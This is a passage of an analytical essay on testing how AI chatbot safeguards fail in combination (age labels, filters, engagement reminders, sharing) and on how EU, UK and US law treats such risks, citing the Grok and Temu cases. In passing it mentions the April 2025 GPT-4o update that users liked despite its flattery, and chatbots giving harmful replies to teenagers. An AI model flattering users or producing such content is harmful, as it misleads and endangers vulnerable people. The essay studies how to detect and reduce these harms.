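Sending the same prompts before and after a launch removes differences between prompts, but other things may change in the meantime. In the tests of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI updated the model at around the same time as it introduced teen mode. A tester could partly solve this by running the prompts on adult accounts too, since they get the new model but not teen mode. The estimate is

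(teen accounts after − teen accounts before) − (adult accounts after − adult accounts before).

The share of crisis replies with a hotline fell by 10 points on the teen accounts. The institute didn't compare this with adult accounts, but if the share had also fallen by, say, 8 points there, teen mode would be responsible for only about 2 of the 10 points. This comparison assumes that, without teen mode, the new model would have affected both kinds of account equally. A company could check this by testing the new model with teen mode off. The comparison also measures a difference between two differences, as a test for an interaction does, so it needs a similarly large sample.

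### Staged rollouts

Companies often launch a feature to a random share of users first. Two overlapping launches can form a factorial test with real people. If the growth team sends reminders to a random half of users and the content team independently tries a new filter on a random half, a quarter of users get both, a quarter get only the reminders, a quarter get only the filter, and a quarter get neither. The company then only needs to analyse the four groups together.

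*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an experiment in which the platform Agnes AI randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a more or a less sociable version of its chatbot for 18 days in December 2025. The experiment tested one feature and had about a tenth of the users needed, by the calculation above, to detect the rare interaction. A product as large as ChatGPT would easily have enough users.

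The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also went through a trial with real users, who liked it. A rollout can reveal a safety problem only if someone measures an outcome that would show it, so a safety team should choose at least one of the outcomes measured.

### Incident data

For the rarest harms, a company may have to learn from past cases. It can check which gaps were open for each injured user and compare the results with those for similar users who were not harmed. If 40% of the injured teenagers had both a wrong label and daily reminders, but only 5% of the unharmed teenagers did, the combination would be worth investigating. This method needs no experiment and can draw on the product's entire user base.

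The comparison doesn't prove cause, since teenagers who lie about their age may differ in other ways. A teenager labeled as an adult also has no parent linked to the account who might complain, so the company may receive the fewest reports about cases where several safeguards failed together. Investigators should therefore also look for warning signs in a random sample of accounts.

### What outsiders can vary

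A researcher outside the company can't loosen its filter or turn off its feed, but many products let users vary more than one thing, such as the age on the account, whether they use the app or the website, whether memory is on, and whether a parent's account is linked. Outsiders could, for example, test each stated age with memory on and off without the company's help. The Youth AI Safety Institute could have measured the effect of a wrong age label by also sending its crisis prompts from its accounts registered as 19.

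For everything else, outsiders need the company to provide a test version whose settings they can change, or to run their test and publish the results. To avoid helping attackers, the company could let researchers choose settings without showing them the filter or the system prompt. Outsiders would still have to trust that the test version behaves like the real one, though they could check this by sending some of the same prompts through ordinary accounts.

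### Products that change during the test

Liao and colleagues warn that their results are only a snapshot, because companies update companion apps and their models without publishing version numbers. If testers finish one cell in May and another in July, they can mistake the effect of an update for the effect of a feature. They should run all the cells side by side, in random order, and repeat a few fixed conversations every day. A sudden change in the replies to those conversations would suggest an update, and the testers could then analyse the runs before and after it separately.

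A company can freeze a version of the product for the test. The results will become outdated as the product changes, but the company doesn't have to repeat all sixteen cells after every update. It could rerun the two or three worst combinations and return to the full design if those results change.

### Conditions too dangerous for real people

No one should deliberately give real teenagers the wrong label and a loose filter to measure the harm. Researchers can use simulated users to test the dangerous combinations, with adults playing some of the roles to check the simulations. Real users can take part when the experiment adds protection. For example, a company with two new safeguards could give each one to a separately chosen random half of users a few weeks before everyone else. Some users would briefly have both, and nobody would have less protection than before.

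If one safeguard is clearly better, the company should stop the test early and give everyone that safeguard. Stopping early may leave it uncertain how the safeguards interact, but preventing injuries matters more than measuring this precisely.

### Audiences in a sandbox

A *sandbox* is a closed copy of a product where testers can experiment without affecting real users. In the app example, simulated classmates can comment on the diet plan, and the chatbot reads their comments. But no real classmates see the plan, copy the request or stop eating because of it. The 1-point difference between sharing alone and no sharing with a loose filter and a wrong label therefore measures only how the comments affect the chatbot, and the full danger of sharing could be much larger.

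A company can measure the audience separately by publishing the chatbot's harmless replies, such as recipes, and counting how many people see each one and how many make a similar request. Combining these counts with the failure rate from the sandbox gives a rough estimate of how many people a dangerous reply would reach. The estimate may be too low because shocking posts can spread further than recipes, so the company should compare it with how far past violations spread before moderators removed them.

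When a company randomises which users get a share button, users without the button still see what their friends post. This makes the two groups more alike, so the test underestimates the button's effect. The company can instead give the same version to everyone in a country, or to everyone in a group of people who mostly follow one another. This captures more of the effect of users copying each other, but because people in a group influence one another, a thousand users in ten groups give much less information than a thousand unconnected users.

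## What the law asks of risk assessments for whole products

Companies can test combinations of gaps voluntarily, but the European Union already requires the largest online services to do something similar. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their design, functioning or "related systems", or from how people use them.

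Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment has to be specific to the service and consider both severity and probability. A company must also examine "whether and how" certain parts of its service influence each risk. legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces the list:

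- recommender systems and any other relevant algorithms
- content moderation systems
- terms and conditions, and how the company enforces them
- systems for selecting and showing advertisements
- the company's data practices

Recommender systems fall under distribution, and moderation and terms fall under content policy. Identity and engagement design aren't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the general duty covers anything in a service's design. Age checks and parental controls appear later in the Act, among the measures a company might take to reduce a risk.

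Companies must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching functions that are "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, they must also keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request.

Companies must then reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the interface, the moderation process or the recommender system. They must consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, since removing too much content is also a risk. An outside auditor checks every year whether each company has met its duties.

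### How far the duty reaches combinations

The Act explicitly covers one combination of problems, illegal content and its spread. A company has to analyse how "amplification and potentially rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content affects its risks, so it can't assess a content failure as if nobody else would see the result. Grok's public image replies had both problems.

The wording is less demanding for other combinations. A company could explain separately how each of the five listed factors influences a risk, without considering what happens when two of them fail together. This would be like estimating the main effects in a factorial test but leaving out the interactions.

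The duty to assess before a launch has a similar weakness. In the invented social app, four changes each passed review, although together they multiplied harm by 36. If the company launched them a month apart, it could argue that none was likely to have a critical impact. The next yearly assessment should reveal the problem, but by then the product might have been harming people for most of a year. But the Act uses the plural "functionalities", so a regulator could reasonably expect a company to assess related changes as a group.

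The Act also doesn't prescribe a method. A company may use STPA or a bow-tie, or write a few pages about each risk. *Making systemic risk assessments work*, a 2024 law article, describes these assessments as "unknown territory for industry, academics, and regulators alike". The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls for consistent and reliable metrics, which would at least let readers compare one year's assessment with the next.

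The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has begun to show which risk assessments it considers inadequate. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu also failed to properly assess the risks linked to its recommender systems and its programme for paying influencers. The Commission therefore expected Temu to consider how illegal products reach buyers as well as how many are on sale.

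The Commission has also treated engagement features as a group, although they are not on the list. In July 2026 it objected to the combination of infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook. The Commission's records list this finding as preliminary, although MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) presents it as final. In February the Commission had made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok over a design that could put people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

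### X's assessments and the Grok investigation

On 26 January 2026, less than two weeks after X restricted Grok's editing of real people's pictures, the European Commission opened an investigation. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X gave the Commission the separate assessment that the Act requires before a company launches a critical new function.

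The Commission also widened an older investigation of X's recommender system, again because of the connection with Grok. X wanted its AI to choose which posts to recommend, according to Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. If the same model makes images and helps decide what people see, a single flaw in it could cause failures in both content policy and distribution.

The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no formal step in the Grok case since the investigation opened. It also shows that the Commission accepted an action plan from X on 15 July, but that plan does not concern Grok. It addresses the breaches that led to a €120 million fine in December 2025, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

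X seems not to have looked for the combination. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The omission is understandable in the first report, because X's first assessment was due in August 2023, a few months before xAI released the chatbot, but it is harder to excuse in the later ones.

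Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system. The Act requires X to assess it in both cases. X could still argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define related systems clearly, because otherwise a platform can choose to leave an integrated service out of its assessment.

On protecting minors, X's reports also focused narrowly on age checks and children's access to the platform, which would have missed the risk to children depicted in images. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" because X judged its controls to be adequate. X may have been right about the controls on images that users upload, but that assessment didn't cover a bot that generates new images and posts them itself.

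Vergnolle's findings come from a summary of a forthcoming study, and the Commission may interpret the reports differently. But the omission of Grok is easy to check, and it is a more basic failure than choosing a poor method, because no method can find an interaction with a part that the company left out of the assessment.

Organising an assessment by risk can also make combinations hard to see. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, reports that Meta organised its first Facebook assessment around seven systemic risks and added one category of its own. This structure closely follows the Act's list of risks, so it is easy to check that nothing on the list is missing. But in the invented app, the fifteen-year-old's meal plan would involve a risk to minors, a risk to health and a recommender system that spreads the plan to other children. A report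 with a separate chapter for each risk could describe all of these without tracing how they combine, from the teenager's false birth year to the next morning's reminder.

### Which part of ChatGPT the EU now covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being.

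The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary chats, in which ChatGPT may answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, as Vergnolle does for Grok. The Commission had not published its full decision by early November.

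A strict division between search and chat would split many conversations. If a teenager asks ChatGPT for a diet, an answer based on plans it looks up online comes from the search function, while an answer based on its training may fall outside the designation. The teenager might not notice the difference, and the same age label would affect both answers. Even an assessment limited to search should therefore examine how often ChatGPT misclassifies teenagers as adults and what it then shows them.

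OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens 13 days before the designation, so it didn't have to do the pre-launch assessment. Once the new duties start, OpenAI may have to assess a comparable change before launching it, at least if the change affects search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine write that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A vetted researcher might ask how many families have linked their accounts, or how often an account registered to an adult turns out to belong to a teenager. OpenAI could dispute such a request if it considers chat outside the designation. The new duties also cover the advertising that OpenAI has begun to bring to ChatGPT in Europe.

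### The British approach

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer to addressing combinations. It requires the regulator, Ofcom, to publish *risk profiles*, which connect characteristics of a service, including its users, functions and business model, with the harms they make more likely. A company must take the relevant profile into account in its own assessment. For example, a company whose service has many child users and private messaging should consider the danger that adults will use the messages to groom children.

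Under the Act, an assessment of risks to children has to consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplaying videos, and how that use changes the risk of harm. The company behind the invented app would have to consider its daily reminders together with its diet content. Companies also have to reassess before any *significant* change to a service's design or operation, which seems a lower threshold than the EU's "critical impact".

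A risk profile is still a checklist and provides no method for estimating the combined effect of two characteristics, but it makes someone more likely to consider them together.

The British law has had a larger gap in its coverage of chatbots. Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok's images in January 2026. In February it explained that a chatbot could fall outside the Act if people used it without contact with other users, it did not search several websites or databases, and it could not produce pornography. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's standalone service, though it could investigate their spread on X. The government promised that month to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

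### American rules and a court ruling

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. It covers several parts of a product. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. For users they know to be minors, they must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

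Because the law uses the word "know", a company that mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult may not owe that teenager the reminders or the protection from explicit images. The law therefore depends on the same age label as the product. A company could also have less reason to improve its age estimates if better estimates mean more duties.

American courts can consider a combination of safety gaps after it has hurt someone. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, including the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. On this reasoning, someone harmed by a chatbot's conversation can still sue over the design that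 made the conversation possible.

This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided which features, if any, caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would address engagement more directly by letting parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. It had not become law by August, when Ambrose (2026) also counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI over Grok on 14 January 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026).

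### Whether broad duties only produce paperwork

Critics of broad duties worry that companies will write long reports and change little. The Digital Services Act makes this easier because it covers what *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls a "long list of broad and ambiguous topics". X submitted its reports on time but still rated the spread of child abuse images as low risk.

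The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements is also good evidence for the objection. The European Commission's preliminary findings of 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), state that Meta identified this risk but that it remained largely unchanged over the first four annual reports. Meta allegedly failed to detect fake accounts that posted the advertisements in bulk, and then gave users poor tools for reporting them. A gap in identity thus combined with a gap in moderation, and annual reporting on the risk apparently closed neither. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides.

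Regulators have done little to make the reports more useful. The Act set up a European Board for Digital Services, which must publish a yearly overview of risks and best practices. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first overview for summarising what companies and others had already published. The Board didn't judge whether the companies had complied, and it named no best practices.

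Still, a written assessment gives a regulator something to check. The Commission fined Temu because its report was too general, and did not first have to link a particular injury to a particular feature. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), concludes that companies need evidence about their own platform and about how its design may contribute to harm. In October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan for fixing the problems. Whether fewer dangerous products reach buyers will be a better test of that plan than the quality of Temu's next report.

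Slow enforcement is a bigger weakness. By the dates on the Commission's list, it took about 19 months from opening proceedings to fine Temu, 24 months to fine X for the first time and 28 months to fine the shopping platform AliExpress. The Grok investigation was only about nine months old when the Commission last updated the list, so it isn't unusually slow. But Grok produced millions of images in days. When a product can change overnight, an assessment before launch is much more valuable than a fine two years later, so X's apparent failure to do that assessment is very serious.

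### General age checks or targeted safeguards

Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, accepts that children need protection from chatbots but opposes age checks for all users. She argues that legislators are copying flawed social media rules, which inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. She prefers narrower measures such as parental controls, standards for conversations about suicide and limits on the misuse of fictional characters popular with children.

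Her main alternative to age checks is a "child flag". A parent would switch it on once on a child's phone, during setup or later, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. The chatbot company wouldn't need to collect an ID or a selfie. The flag would also work from the first message, whereas age prediction in ChatGPT can take up to two weeks.

In the bow-tie example of sexual stories, a flag that corrected half of the wrong age labels would prevent about a third of the events, a large gain for little intrusion. The benefit could be smaller, because parents who set the flag may already make sure their child's account has the right age. An opt-in flag doesn't help a teenager whose parents never set it or who borrows an adult's phone.

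This is the best reply in favour of general age checks, since they don't depend on a parent's attention, but they also make mistakes. Using the flag and age prediction together would help if the two fail for different teenagers.

Ambrose's narrower approach is weak on engagement. She advises against regulating time limits, treating chatbots as addictive or making a scapegoat of sycophancy, though she wants parents to be able to set limits. She is right that the evidence on dependence is limited. But a rule about suicide conversations will work less well if safeguards weaken in long conversations and nobody has to examine the features that make conversations long.

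Targeted rules work best when legislators already know the harm and can describe it. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, addresses the content failure behind Grok's images without waiting for an assessment of a whole platform. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are a better answer than vigorously enforcing the old ones. The ban is easier to understand and test, since an inspector can submit a clothed photograph and check the output. It wouldn't help with a combination that nobody has thought to ban, such as a strict diet, a false birth year and a daily reminder.
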